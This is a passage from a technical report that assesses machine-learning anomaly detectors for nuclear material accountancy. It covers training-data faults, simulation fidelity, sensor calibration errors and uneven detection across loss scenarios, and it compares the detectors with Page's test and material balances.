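| Representativeness | The data cover the conditions the detector will meet | The training years contain no shutdown |

### Faults in the records

A single entry in the wrong unit can damage a whole training set. Developers usually rescale each variable before training so that large numbers do not dominate. Shoman and Honnold scaled theirs to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a plant's batches weigh between 2 and 3 kg, and a clerk enters a 2.5 kg batch in grams, as 2,500. If the developer sets the scale by the smallest and largest values, the wrong entry becomes 1 and the correct entries all fall between 0 and 0.0004. The model can then hardly tell a 2 kg batch from a 3 kg batch. A range check would catch this mistake, but it would miss two swapped digits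 that leave a plausible weight.

Late records are harder to deal with because they are a normal part of accounting. In the United States, the *Accounting reports* section (1980) of the Code of Federal Regulations bases reports on the data available on the reporting date and allows later corrections. If a 5 kg shipment leaves a plant before its record arrives, the account shows a 5 kg loss until the record comes in. A developer who downloads the account a year later sees only the corrected version. A detector's training data then lacks the gaps that will appear in new reports every month.

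The quality of declarations also depends on the State. Each State must maintain its own system of accounting and control, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains, and according to the IAEA's guide to providing information, procedures will vary with the size and complexity of a nuclear programme. The IAEA's report on 2012, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), found that some States had yet to set up such a system. Several had also not cooperated enough to resolve the IAEA's questions, including whether their declarations were correct and complete. Much may have improved since then, but a developer who wants a long training history will have to use data from those years.

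Transit matching gives some idea of the scale of the problem. The IAEA checks that each reported shipment of material between two areas has a corresponding receipt, and vice versa. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* gives a total of about 900,000 reported transactions a year, of which about 500,000 concern transfers. The IAEA's software could automatically match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. Even if every transfer were domestic, people would have to sort out about 25,000 a year, and the real number must be higher because some are foreign.

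The rate of unmatched transfers is not an error rate, because both reports of a transfer may be correct and the software may fail to match them only because the two sides call the batch by different names. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* notes that receivers are encouraged to report the shipper's batch name alongside their own, with varying success. Other mismatches are real. In slides from 2016, the U.S. Department of Energy asks facilities to give prompt notice of cancelled shipments and partial receipts, since either can leave one side's record without a proper counterpart.

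The low matching rate for foreign transfers causes problems for a learned detector whether or not the developer includes unmatched transfers in the training data. If the developer includes them, the detector learns to treat a foreign shipment without a matching receipt as normal, although transit matching is meant to detect missing receipts. Excluding them removes most foreign trade from the training set, and the remaining foreign transfers come disproportionately from partners whose paperwork agrees.

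### A hundred years of operation

In 2021, Shoman and colleagues tested how well their detector performed with less training data. They trained it on the full set of 100 simulated operating years and on smaller sets, then compared how often it detected losses in the four test scenarios. They left out measurement error to isolate the effect of data quantity, so a detector at a real plant would probably do worse.

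The detection probability fell as the training set shrank, and fell most for the losses that were already hardest to detect. For these losses, it dropped sharply at certain training set sizes.

The shortage affects both stages of the detector. The isolation forest learns from the neural networks' residuals. With less data, it has fewer residuals to learn from, and their quality is poorer because the networks predict less well. The researchers generated new data for the forest, so a detector with "10 years" of training data had used 20, and the 100-year reference amounts to 200 years of operation, which is longer than reprocessing has existed.

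As the training set shrank, prediction errors grew only a little for the plant's separation columns but considerably for the evaporator. The researchers did not fully understand why, but suggested that more complex operations need more examples. Another possible reason is that the evaporator works in batches. A year contains 6,480 hourly readings from the columns, but each evaporator batch gives its network only one example. If so, "years of data" is a poor measure of whether a training set is large enough, because a year may provide enough examples for one vessel but not for another.

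The sharp drops come largely from the alarm rule. Take the researchers' example of a rule that requires 30 off-normal hours in a 50-hour window. Suppose a certain loss used to produce 30 such hours on average, and a detector with less training finds 27. It still recognises 90% as many hours, but it raises far fewer alarms. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. If every hour independently has the same probability $p$ of being off-normal, then

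$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{k=30}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{50-k}$$

An average of 30 hours corresponds to $p = 0.6$ and an alarm probability of about 56% for one window, while an average of 27 corresponds to $p = 0.54$ and about 24%. A 10% decline in recognised hours therefore cuts the chance of an alarm by more than half. Neighbouring hours at a plant are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but the mechanism is the same. If a more obvious loss produced 45 off-normal hours, a fall to 42 would have almost no effect on the chance of an alarm, which helps to explain why detection declined less in the easy scenarios.

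Lowering the requirement to 27 would recover some of the lost detections but cause more false alarms. The researchers considered their alarm rule too inflexible and wanted a better one.

Getting more data is not straightforward either, because a plant would probably have to combine several measurement campaigns, each of which adds its own calibration errors to the training set. Other fields often handle small datasets with transfer learning, in which a model first trained on a task with plenty of data needs less data to learn a related one. Shoman and colleagues mention this method but regard its usefulness for this problem as unknown.

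### When "normal" records are not normal

An unsupervised detector depends on its training records coming from normal operation. A researcher can ensure this in a simulation, but at a real plant "normal" means only that the balances closed within their limits and nobody found anything wrong. The records may therefore include undiscovered errors or losses, which machine-learning researchers call contamination of the training data.

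Suppose a tank's level should read 100 units under certain conditions, but a faulty sensor reads 97 in a tenth of the training hours. A network that minimises the average squared error will predict the average reading, which is 99.7. When the fault recurs, the residual is 2.7 instead of 3, and healthy hours have a residual of −0.3 instead of zero. If the sensor was faulty throughout the training period, the network predicts 97, so the fault produces no residual and the detector treats it as normal. The detector may well raise an alarm when a technician replaces the sensor. An undiscovered loss of material would distort the baseline in the same way.

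Repeated errors can also mislead an isolation forest. When several unusual residuals are similar, each has close neighbours and takes more cuts to separate than a lone one would, so it can look more normal.

The forest's contamination rate only sets the cut-off for the anomaly score. It does not find or remove bad records, which is why Shoman and colleagues could set it at 2% for data with no contamination at all. In their design, the forest also runs too late to keep bad records out of training, because it receives only residuals, and by then the networks have learned from every record.

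Removing unusual records before training can also cause problems, because it makes normal variation look smaller than it is. Suppose a variable is normally distributed when nothing is wrong, and a cautious developer deletes every value more than two standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation of the remaining data is about 12% smaller than the true one. A one-sided alarm threshold calculated from it for a 5% false alarm probability would produce false alarms more than 7% of the time. It is better to find out why a record is unusual, but the people and logbooks that could explain old records may be gone.

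The 2021 study did not test this sort of contamination. A researcher could do so without much difficulty by adding known errors to simulated training data and measuring how much detection worsens.

Supervised detectors have a related problem with labels, even in a simulation. Shoman and Honnold (2022) divided each simulated year into 200-hour windows and labelled each one "loss" or "no loss". The correct label is unclear if, for example, a loss begins ten hours before the window ends. They raised the question of how much of a window must be affected before it counts as a loss, but did not investigate it.

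The developers also usually adjusted the training data so that about half the windows contained a loss, because a model trained on very few losses can score well by calling everything normal. This is a standard technique, but it makes losses much more common in training than they would be in a plant. The developers then have to set the alarm threshold using data with a realistic proportion of losses, or the model may raise far too many alarms.

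### What a simulation has to get right

Simulation avoids much of this trouble. It can produce as many years of operating data as computing time allows, with no undiscovered errors, and the researcher knows exactly when each loss begins and ends. It is also almost the only source of examples of loss because, as Shoman and Honnold point out, plant data will not include deliberate removals of material.

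The case for relying on simulated data is an argument by resemblance: the detector works on simulated data, the simulated data are like the plant's, and so the detector will work at the plant. The claim that they are alike has several parts:

- the simulated process behaves like the real one in the variables that the detector uses;
- the simulated instruments make the same kinds of error as the real ones;
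- the training years cover the range of conditions the plant will go through;
- a simulated loss changes the readings as a real loss would.

Anyone with access to the plant's records could test most of this by comparing simulated normal operation with those records. The claim about losses is much harder to test because there are few real examples. It rests on physics, which is fairly reliable for the missing mass, and on the designers' assumptions about how the rest of the process responds, which may be less reliable.

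In their 2021 study, Shoman and colleagues used isotope masses instead of gamma spectra. They considered mass a reasonable substitute because a constant relates it to the gamma signal. Such assumptions need checking, because this one holds only for a fixed detector, vessel and solution. In a working plant, the density of the solution can change, deposits can build up on the walls and neighbouring vessels can add to the background. All of these alter the signal measured for a given mass, and an anomaly-detection model trained on masses cannot learn which alterations are harmless.

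### An experiment with wrong averages

In 2022, Shoman and Honnold tested how closely a simulation has to match the plant it represents. They used a simulated gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium, with eight halls of centrifuges. Its 144 variables all came from places outside the halls that inspectors might be able to reach. They were pressures, temperatures and masses inferred from radiation, like those available from the Online Enrichment Monitor, an instrument that measures uranium gas as it flows through a pipe. The detector was InceptionTime, a supervised neural network that slides filters of several lengths along a time series to detect both short and long patterns.

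The researchers used the wrong averages for the temperature and pressure variables in the training data and the correct ones in the evaluation data. This simulates the mistake of a developer who models a plant's behaviour correctly but gets its usual operating values wrong. The researchers expected performance to fall.

They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged windows that really contain a loss) and recall (the share of loss windows that the detector flags):

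$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect score is 1. The scores below are for detectors trained and evaluated on the same loss scenario.

| Loss scenario | F1, correct averages | F1, wrong averages |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest to detect | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Intermediate | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Hardest to detect | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The wrong averages did no visible harm, and the researchers' explanation is that the models gave the temperature and pressure variables little weight. They had examined the models with SHAP, a method that estimates how far each variable pushes a model's output up or down, and found that the inferred masses often mattered most. If $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to variable $i$ and $b_i$ is the error in that variable's average, then for small errors the output changes by roughly

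$$\Delta \approx \sum_i w_i\, b_i$$

An error of 0.2 in a variable with a sensitivity of 0.01 moves the output by only 0.002. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the same error would move the output by 0.1, which could be enough to change the classification. Shoman and Honnold therefore expect that wrong averages for the mass variables would reduce performance, but they did not test this.

They conclude that a simulation may need to be accurate only for the variables that matter most. This would be very useful, since a detailed model of every plant would be expensive, but the evidence is still thin. The score for the hardest scenario rose from 0.80 to 0.96 when the detector was trained on wrong data, which should not improve it. The rise is probably chance variation between training runs. If chance can move a score that far, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of harm from the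 wrong data.

The error was also mild, since the timing of operations and the relationships between variables stayed correct, and both datasets came from the same simulator. Using SHAP to decide what to model carefully is somewhat circular. If a simulator understates how much a loss disturbs the pressure, the model will learn to give pressure little weight, and the SHAP analysis will then suggest that pressure does not need to be simulated accurately. Asking experts which variables matter, as Shoman and Honnold also propose, would be a useful check.

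### Near-perfect scores on simulated spectra

Researchers at the University of Sharjah reported near-perfect scores in 2026 for machine-learning models that assayed uranium from simulated gamma spectra. These models measure material, so their output could supply a figure for a material balance, whereas the Sandia detectors look for a change in a plant's behaviour. The scores are good evidence that the simulated spectra contain enough information to give the right answer and that the models can extract it. Simulated spectra are a sensible place to start, because models that failed on clean simulations would be unlikely to succeed on measured spectra.

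Test results on simulated spectra are much weaker evidence of how a model will perform on measured spectra than of how it will perform on other simulated spectra. When the training and test spectra both come from a simulation, a wrong assumption about the container or the detector affects both, so it does not lower the model's test score.

The Sharjah researchers simulated a high-purity germanium detector, which separates gamma rays of similar energy very well. However, the IAEA is adopting the H3D M400 as its main tool for measuring enrichment in the field, according to *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025). The M400 is compact and works at room temperature, but its resolution is only medium. Its four cadmium zinc telluride crystals are each divided into an 11 × 11 grid, and performance varies across them. A model trained on sharp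 germanium spectra would at least need retraining for the M400.

Even a model with a genuine near-perfect score can make errors large enough to matter to an inspector. Suppose a model estimates enrichment for samples spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and achieves an $R^2$ of 0.999, so it accounts for 99.9% of the variance. The standard deviation of the true values is about 29 percentage points, so the typical error is $29 \times \sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.9$ points. For reactor fuel enriched to 4.5%, an error of that size would be a fifth of the true value.

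A test is more informative when the conditions differ between training and evaluation. *The Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Isotope Identification* reports a test of four classifiers that were trained on one dataset and evaluated on twelve others with different distances, shielding and background radiation.

Training on data from physical sensors does not remove the problem. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026) describes models that use vibrations and sound to monitor a machine that chops fuel elements for pyroprocessing, a form of reprocessing that uses molten salt. The models performed worse in conditions they were not trained on, where the best had F1 scores of 56 to 69%. The researchers pointed to the difficulty of generalising to new sensors.

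### Cleaning, tracing and mixing data

The simplest remedy is to reconcile records before training. The United States already reconciles the records behind its declarations. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's slides, the national accounting database takes one to three weeks to reconcile a facility's data, and staff need another two or three days to prepare and send the reports. Other proposals aim to make transfers easier to match. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* proposes using container numbers as an additional link between the two sides' reports, and *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* deals with matching US exports to foreign receipts.

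All this work aims to improve the accounts, and its benefit to a learned detector is inferred. Reconciliation can even harm a detector meant to examine reports as they arrive, because the detector will have learned from much cleaner data than it receives. A developer could avoid this by keeping both versions of the reports, training on the originals and using the corrections to identify which entries were wrong.

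Data audits look for errors that remain after reconciliation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has set out business rules and good practices for Code 10, the IAEA's reporting format, and a program can check records against such rules without machine learning. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Algorithms for Scrutiny of Mandatory State Reports Declarations to the IAEA* describes a project to detect irregularities in State reports. Oak Ridge's outlier test, described in *Machine Learning Approaches for Nuclear Material Accounting Data from Irradiation and Reprocessing*, could serve the same purpose, and its response to deliberately corrupted records is modest evidence in its favour. But a statistical audit learns what is typical from the records it is checking, so it is better at finding isolated mistakes than mistakes repeated for years.

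Provenance records would help with repeated mistakes. If an operator discovers that a scale was faulty for six months, a developer who knows which values came from that scale can remove them and retrain the model. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built a demonstration of a distributed ledger for IAEA work, following studies in 2017 and 2018. A distributed ledger is a shared record that several parties hold copies of, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. It could preserve the history of a declaration, but it would also preserve any measurement errors. An ordinary database with a complete log of changes might be enough for training.

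Mixing real and simulated data has the most direct support, though the evidence comes from measuring uranium rather than detecting losses. In *Machine learning framework for predicting uranium enrichments from M400 CZT gamma spectra*, Bae and Hu used a large collection of measured M400 spectra and software that models the detector's response to analyse and generate spectra. Measurements tie the model to the real instrument, and simulation can add examples of enrichments or containers that are rare in the collection. Accountancy has no comparable collection of plant data. If a developer did obtain data from real years of a plant's operation, it would probably be most valuable as a test set, since it could show how many false alarms a detector trained on simulated data would raise at that plant.

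## Measurement error and mismatched sensors

Real operating data would bring calibration errors into the training set, and these errors affect a learned detector differently from a material balance. According to Shoman and colleagues, a balance is sensitive to error in general because it adds up amounts of material, whereas the detector is mainly sensitive to mismatches between sensors because it compares signals from different places in the plant.

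### A gap with nothing missing

Suppose plutonium solution flows past sensor A, through a vessel and past sensor B, and no material goes missing on the way. A network predicts B's reading from A's. If the true amount is $T$ and the sensors have systematic errors $S_A$ and $S_B$, the residual is roughly

$$r \approx T\,(S_A - S_B) + \text{random error}$$

If sensor A reads 1% high and sensor B reads 2% low, the prediction consistently exceeds B's reading by about 3%, which looks the same as a 3% loss between the two sensors. If both read 1% high, or even 10% high, the errors cancel and only noise remains. For this purpose, the sensors don't have to be accurate if their errors are the same percentage in the same direction.

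Each new calibration produces a new gap between sensors, so the gap in use can differ from the one in training. A constant gap would do no harm, because the network would learn it as part of normal behaviour. If each sensor's systematic error has a standard deviation of 1%, the gap between two sensors has a standard deviation of 1.41%, and about one pair in thirty will differ by 3% or more.

A network trained on many calibrations learns the average gap between paired sensors, which is close to zero. When it monitors a pair that differs by 3%, it produces large residuals even though no material is missing. The developer has to set the alarm threshold high enough that most such gaps don't trigger it, so the detector misses many real losses.

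### What happens when calibrations are pooled

The cost of combining several measurement campaigns is easy to work out for a single sensor with 1% random error and 1% systematic error. Within one calibration, the readings scatter around a slightly wrong centre with a spread of 1%. Across many calibrations, the centres scatter as well:

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{(1\%)^2 + (1\%)^2} \approx 1.41\%$$

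Now suppose a loss shifts the reading by 2%, and the false alarm probability is 5%. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the detection probability is

$$P_D = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\%}{\sigma} - 1.645\right)$$

This gives about 64% for a spread of 1% and about 41% for a spread of 1.41%. The 64% figure assumes the analyst knows the centre for the current calibration, which requires some readings from normal operation since the last calibration.

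Adding more campaigns doesn't help. A larger pooled dataset gives a better estimate of the 1.41% spread but does not make it any smaller.

The gap widens if the detector averages its readings. An average of 25 independent readings has a random error of only 0.2%, so within one calibration a 2% shift is ten standard deviations and almost impossible to miss. In the pooled data, averaging leaves the 1% systematic error unchanged, so the spread falls only to 1.02% and the detection probability rises only to 62%. Pooling therefore loses most of the benefit of hourly readings.

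An analyst using Page's test on SITMUF does not know the systematic error in advance either, but the earlier balances in the SITMUF calculation contain information about errors that persist. The same idea applied to the single sensor shows how much this can help. After $n$ readings under one calibration, the analyst can estimate the systematic error and subtract it, which leaves a spread of

$$\sigma_n = 1\% \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n+1}}$$

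The standard deviation of the prediction error is 1.41% for the first reading ($n = 0$), the same as in the pooled data. After nine readings it falls to 1.05%, and the probability of detecting an abrupt 2% shift is about 60%, close to the 64% for a known centre. The analyst can estimate the centre from earlier readings in this way only because the covariance matrix specifies which errors persist and how large they are likely to be. A network trained on pooled readings lacks this information unless its developer supplies it.

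### The limits of neural networks

Shoman and Burr (2021), in *Impact of Safeguards Measurement Errors on Deep Neural Networks*, investigated why measurement error harms neural networks more than it harms traditional accountancy. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of possible values for each weight and so gives a range of predictions. Its task was to learn a simple curve,

$$y = \sin(x) + 10, \qquad -3\pi \le x \le 3\pi$$

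from readings of $x$ and $y$ that both contained random and systematic errors. They compared error levels of 1%, 3% and 5%.

The network became less certain of its predictions as the systematic error increased. This is expected because the curve varies only between 9 and 11, and a 5% error on a value of 10 is 0.5, a quarter of that range. Shoman and Burr point out that a detector cannot reliably identify an anomaly that lies within the uncertainty of its predictions. The experiment illustrates the problem but does not quantify it, because a sine wave is far simpler than plant data and they gave no detection probabilities.

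Shoman and Burr argue more generally that pooling makes an unsupervised detector based on regression "guaranteed" to perform worse than traditional methods. Training fits the network to the distribution of its training data, and in their example pooling widens that distribution from a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4. Traditional tests work with one set of systematic errors at a time.

Shoman and Burr are more cautious in the abstract of their conference paper, where they write that their results "suggest" neural models cannot outperform established statistical methods when developers use standard training methods and loss functions (the formulas that training minimises). This wording seems better because the argument assumes that the network learns from pooled readings without knowing which calibration each one belongs to, and that the process signals are no more informative than the material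 balance. A detector might do better if either assumption doesn't hold for it.

### The cross-calibration experiment

Sandia had already found that a learned detector could do much better if the sensors agreed. In their 2020 slides, *Advances in Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility*, Shoman and Cipiti compared their detector with Page's test on a simulated reprocessing plant. Every measurement had 1% random error and 1% systematic error. Each simulated loss was one significant quantity of plutonium, but the losses lasted for different numbers of balance periods.

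The researchers ran the comparison twice. In the first run, each sensor had its own systematic error, as in current plants. The second run simulated cross-calibration, in which the operator calibrates the sensors against one another, so all the sensors had the same nonzero bias.

The table gives the detection probabilities for the three longer losses.

| Duration of loss (balance periods) | Page's test, separate calibration | Learned detector, separate calibration | Page's test, cross-calibration | Learned detector, cross-calibration |
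|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

With separate calibration, the learned detector was nearly useless for these losses. If the false alarm probability was the usual 5%, random alarms would have given a detection probability of 0.05. For a loss lasting half a balance period, cross-calibration raised the learned detector's detection probability from 0.38 to 1.00. Page's test reached 0.84 with the same cross-calibrated sensors.

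The size of the improvement makes sense given the pooling example. Once the sensors share a bias, most of the remaining residual is random error, which the detector can average out over many hourly readings. The 1% random error was the same in both runs, so the mismatch between sensors must have caused most of the detector's poor performance. A plot in the slides shows the mismatch as a steady offset between the predicted and observed readings.

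The results for Page's test are harder to explain. Shoman and colleagues say that traditional methods did not benefit significantly from cross-calibration in their 2021 comparison, but in the 2020 slides the test's probability of detecting the 1.5-period loss rose from 0.22 to 0.45. If each figure came from about 100 simulated years, as in the 2021 study, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

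In principle, a material balance should benefit too, because a bias shared by every measurement nearly cancels out of MUF. One possible reason for the modest gain is that a balance uses far fewer readings, so its random errors average out less. The analysts may also have kept a covariance matrix that treated the systematic errors as independent, which would make sigma MUF too large for matched sensors and the test less sensitive than it could be. Neither the slides nor the 2021 paper settles this. If Page's test were adjusted for cross-calibrated sensors, the learned detector's lead over it could be smaller than the table suggests.

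### When process data can beat a balance

Shoman and Honnold set out a more general condition in an appendix to their 2022 report. Let $\mu$ be the mean of a signal in normal operation, $\mu^*$ its mean during a loss and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Process monitoring data (PM) can improve on a single material balance only if

$$\frac{|\mu_{\text{PM}} - \mu^*_{\text{PM}}|}{\sigma_{\text{PM}}} > \frac{|\mu_{\text{MUF}} - \mu^*_{\text{MUF}}|}{\sigma_{\text{MUF}}}$$

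The loss must shift the process signal by more standard deviations than it shifts MUF. A loss of 8 kg with a sigma MUF of 2.4 kg shifts MUF by about 3.3 standard deviations. A bulk mass reading with an uncertainty of 0.1% would therefore have to change by more than 0.33%, and a gamma reading with an uncertainty of 5% by more than about 17%.

Cross-calibration helps by reducing $\sigma_{\text{PM}}$. Much of a gamma detector's uncertainty may be systematic error, which cancels when detectors that share it are compared. The loss changes the signal by the same amount as before, but the noise is smaller.

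When sensors have systematic errors, a network gains nothing by comparing the same two measurements that a material balance already uses. Suppose 833 kg of plutonium passes two sensors in a month, each with an independent systematic error of 1%, and 8 kg goes missing between them. Ignoring random error and inventories, the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (sigma MUF) is about 11.8 kg, so the ratio of the loss to sigma MUF is 0.68. For the network, the loss is a 0.96% shift in the difference between the sensors, against a spread of 1.41%, which gives the same ratio. To do better, the network needs signals that the balance leaves out, or some way to reduce the error.

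Shoman and Honnold state the condition for each process signal separately, but a detector can combine several. If the signals' errors are independent, the combined ratio is the square root of the sum of the squared ratios, so twelve signals that each have a ratio of 1 would together reach about 3.5. Shared errors can reduce this gain considerably.

Researchers also cannot tell from the condition whether a detector will beat Page's test. Shoman and Honnold say that finding out requires experiments.

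Process data are more likely to be useful where material balances perform badly. Evans (2024), in *Safeguards applications*, gives the example of liquid-fuelled molten salt reactors, whose large inventories of fissile material could make traditional accountancy difficult. Evans suggests that signals the plant already collects for operations could help detect losses, although features specific to each design might limit the method.

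#### Why squared error does not get around the limit

Neural networks can learn very complicated relationships, so one might hope that a large enough network would see through the measurement error. The usual training objective rules this out. For a given input $x$, the expected squared error of a prediction $f(x)$ is

$$E\big[(y - f(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) + \big(E[y \mid x] - f(x)\big)^2$$

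Training can reduce only the last term, by moving the prediction closer to the average reading for that input. A larger network or a longer training run can at best bring that term to zero. The variance term remains, and it includes the measurement error of the sensor that produces $y$. If the input contains no information about that sensor's current bias, even a perfect network cannot predict the bias.

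Shoman and Honnold make a related point in terms of probability. Minimising squared error is equivalent to choosing the network that makes the training data most likely, if the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance. Readings that share a calibration violate the independence assumption. A thousand of them contain a lot of information about random error but only one example of a systematic error, whereas the training objective counts them as a thousand separate examples.

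A developer could also let the network estimate the noise variance instead of fixing it. The uncertainty range would then be more realistic, but no narrower.

### Matching sensors in a working plant

The simulated cross-calibration gave every sensor exactly the same bias, which no real procedure could do. The match needed in practice can be estimated from a loss of 8 kg, which shifts the signal by 0.96% when spread evenly over a monthly flow of 833 kg. Detecting this loss 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm probability requires the signal's standard deviation to be no more than 0.96/3.28, or about 0.29%. Even if averaging removed all the random error, the biases of two sensors could each vary around their common value with a standard deviation of only about 0.2%. This is a demanding target for gamma measurements, although it applies only to the sensors' agreement, not their absolute accuracy.

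To match the sensors, the operator would need a common reference, such as a well-characterised solution that every sensor could measure. This would be awkward in a reprocessing plant because heavy shielding limits access to the equipment, and the sensors monitor vessels with different shapes, wall thicknesses and background radiation. An evaporator also concentrates the solution, so the sensors before and after it measure different concentrations, and a match at one concentration may not hold at another. The operator would have to repeat at least part of the procedure whenever someone replaced or recalibrated a sensor. If the IAEA relied on the detector, its inspectors would need to verify the calibration independently.

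Shoman and colleagues acknowledge that measurement error has many sources and could be difficult to resolve in a real plant. The published comparisons cover only fully independent biases and identical ones. It would be useful to repeat the simulation with imperfectly matched sensors, for example with differences of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5% between them, to see whether performance declines gradually or sharply.

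Cross-calibration does not appear to have been tested with physical sensors in any published work. The closest experiment used a test loop that circulates water and radioactive tracers to imitate the movement of nuclear material through a reprocessing plant. *Detecting and Quantifying Diversion in an Experimental Aqueous Reprocessing Loop* describes how researchers used radiation sensors and other instruments to detect and quantify abnormal behaviour in the loop. In an earlier version of the loop, radiation detectors picked up signals from neighbouring parts of the equipment, so the researchers could not isolate every fault. Such cross-talk changes with the amount of material nearby, so matching the sensors once would not remove it. The loop could be a good place to test cross-calibration.

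In *New Approaches Utilizing Process Monitoring Data and Machine Learning*, a briefing for a National Academies study of nuclear fuel cycles, Sandia researchers Cipiti and Shoman (2021) reported the large improvement from cross-calibration in simulation. They still judged that applying machine learning to accountancy "appears to be less promising" than applying it to images and text, and they called for more research to find out whether any approach was viable.

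### Modelling the error instead

If the sensors cannot be matched, the developer can try to account for the mismatch, most simply by estimating each sensor's bias from the residuals and correcting the predictions. Shoman and Cipiti show an attempt at a simple correction in their slides and identify nonlinear feedback as a problem. A likely reason is that a neural network does not pass an input error unchanged to its output, so the correction depends on what the plant is doing. The residuals by themselves also cannot show whether an offset comes from a sensor or a real change in the plant, so a correction needs independent evidence, such as a measurement of a known standard.

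A more thorough method is to include the calibration period in the model. The developer labels each reading with its calibration and treats the systematic error as an unknown quantity that all readings from that period share. In training, this means replacing the sum of squared residuals $\mathbf{r}^T\mathbf{r}$ with

$$\mathbf{r}^T\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{r}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors. The detector would then use the same kind of prior knowledge as SITMUF, with the same dependence on the stated instrument uncertainties. Shoman and Burr's negative conclusion covers only standard loss functions, so this possibility remains open.

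Errors in the input also make the network underestimate how strongly the output depends on that input. If the true input varies with a standard deviation of 3% and its pooled measurement error is 1.41%, a simple regression learns only $9/(9+2) \approx 82\%$ of the true slope. *Measurement error models* (Liu, Ke and Hu, 2022) covers statistical methods for this problem, including some that use deep neural networks. Such methods often assume that each reading has its own independent error, so a safeguards version would have to allow for errors that last a whole calibration period.

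Shoman and Burr suggest reducing the need for data, either with techniques that learn from few examples or with simpler models. If one campaign provided enough data, analysts would not need to pool several. Earlier work on enrichment plants gives some support for simpler models, which were competitive with traditional accountancy, according to Shoman and Honnold. However, analysts had to calibrate many alarm thresholds for them.

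Researchers in other fields have added physical laws to neural networks. *Physics-informed State-space Neural Networks for transport phenomena* describes models trained on both sensor data and the equations for each component, because purely data-driven methods lack constraints such as conservation of mass. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) combined physical modelling with a neural network to detect pipeline leaks and validated the system with field data (*Developing a Digital Twin System Based on a Physics-informed Neural Network*).

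*Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to water distribution. Its detector takes apparent violations of the conservation of mass and energy as inputs, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.979 on BATADAL, a benchmark of simulated attacks on a water network. It also remained robust to 15% noise in the model's parameters. That is encouraging, but robustness to parameter errors does not establish robustness to a persistent bias in a sensor.

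Conservation of mass alone cannot distinguish a biased sensor from a loss. If one sensor reads 1% high and another reads 2% low, conservation appears to be violated by 3% even when nothing is missing. Measurements from several connected areas can help, because an error in a sensor on the boundary between two areas produces a false loss in one and a false gain of the same size in the other, while a real loss produces no matching gain. But the covariance matrix in a traditional analysis can already represent this pattern, so it is unclear how much a neural network would add.

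Sandia has also continued to develop the traditional methods. In September 2025, Shoman, Taconi and colleagues reported in *MPACT Safeguards Modeling* that they had added a new statistical test to MAPIT, the laboratory's material accountancy software, and three facilities to its library of plant models.

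## Uneven performance across loss patterns, plants and States

For a sensor, bias means systematic error. Machine-learning researchers also call a model biased if it makes more mistakes on some groups of cases than on others, a problem more clearly called "uneven performance". Recalibrating the instruments does not fix it, because a detector with perfect instruments can still catch one kind of loss almost every time and another almost never.

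A detector may miss some loss patterns more often than others. It may also work at one plant but fail at another, or raise more false alarms in one State than in another. Researchers have measured the differences between loss patterns in simulations. They expect differences between plants but have barely tested for them, and differences between States are almost entirely inferred.

### Training on one loss and testing on another

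The best measurements of how performance varies between loss patterns come from the simulated centrifuge plant that Shoman and Honnold also used for their experiment with wrong averages. They modelled three scenarios, each with one significant quantity lost from a single location. The location and rate of loss varied, but the measurement uncertainty stayed the same. The loss that stood out most from that uncertainty was the easiest to detect.

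The researchers trained the InceptionTime network on one scenario at a time, then tested it on all three scenarios and on data with no loss. This represents an inspectorate that knows of, and can simulate, only one serious way for material to go missing. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Loss seen in training | Tested on no loss | Tested on easiest | Tested on intermediate | Tested on hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
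| Easiest | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Intermediate | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Hardest | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Each model scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on the loss it was trained on and between 0.00 and 0.14 on the other two. The difficulty of the losses does not explain this gap, because the model trained on the hardest loss scored only 0.14 on the easiest.

The SHAP analysis suggests that location is the main reason. When the researchers tested the model trained on the easiest loss on that loss, readings near the affected location moved its output by roughly 0.2. When they tested it on the intermediate loss, no variable moved the output by more than about 0.002. The model had learned to rely on sensors in one part of the plant, and the intermediate loss occurred in another.

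Slides from two months earlier, Shoman and Honnold's *Limitations for Data-driven Safeguards at Enrichment Facilities* (2022), show a similar pattern in a smaller simulated plant with four loss scenarios. A model trained on the first scenario scored 0.84 on the third, which was not in its training data but affected a location that the first had also affected. A model trained on the second scenario, which did not affect that location, scored 0.01 on the third. Shoman and Honnold write in the abstract of the conference paper that real-world limitations and scarce data ultimately prevent the development of a more effective data-driven system for enrichment plants.

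### What the scores mean

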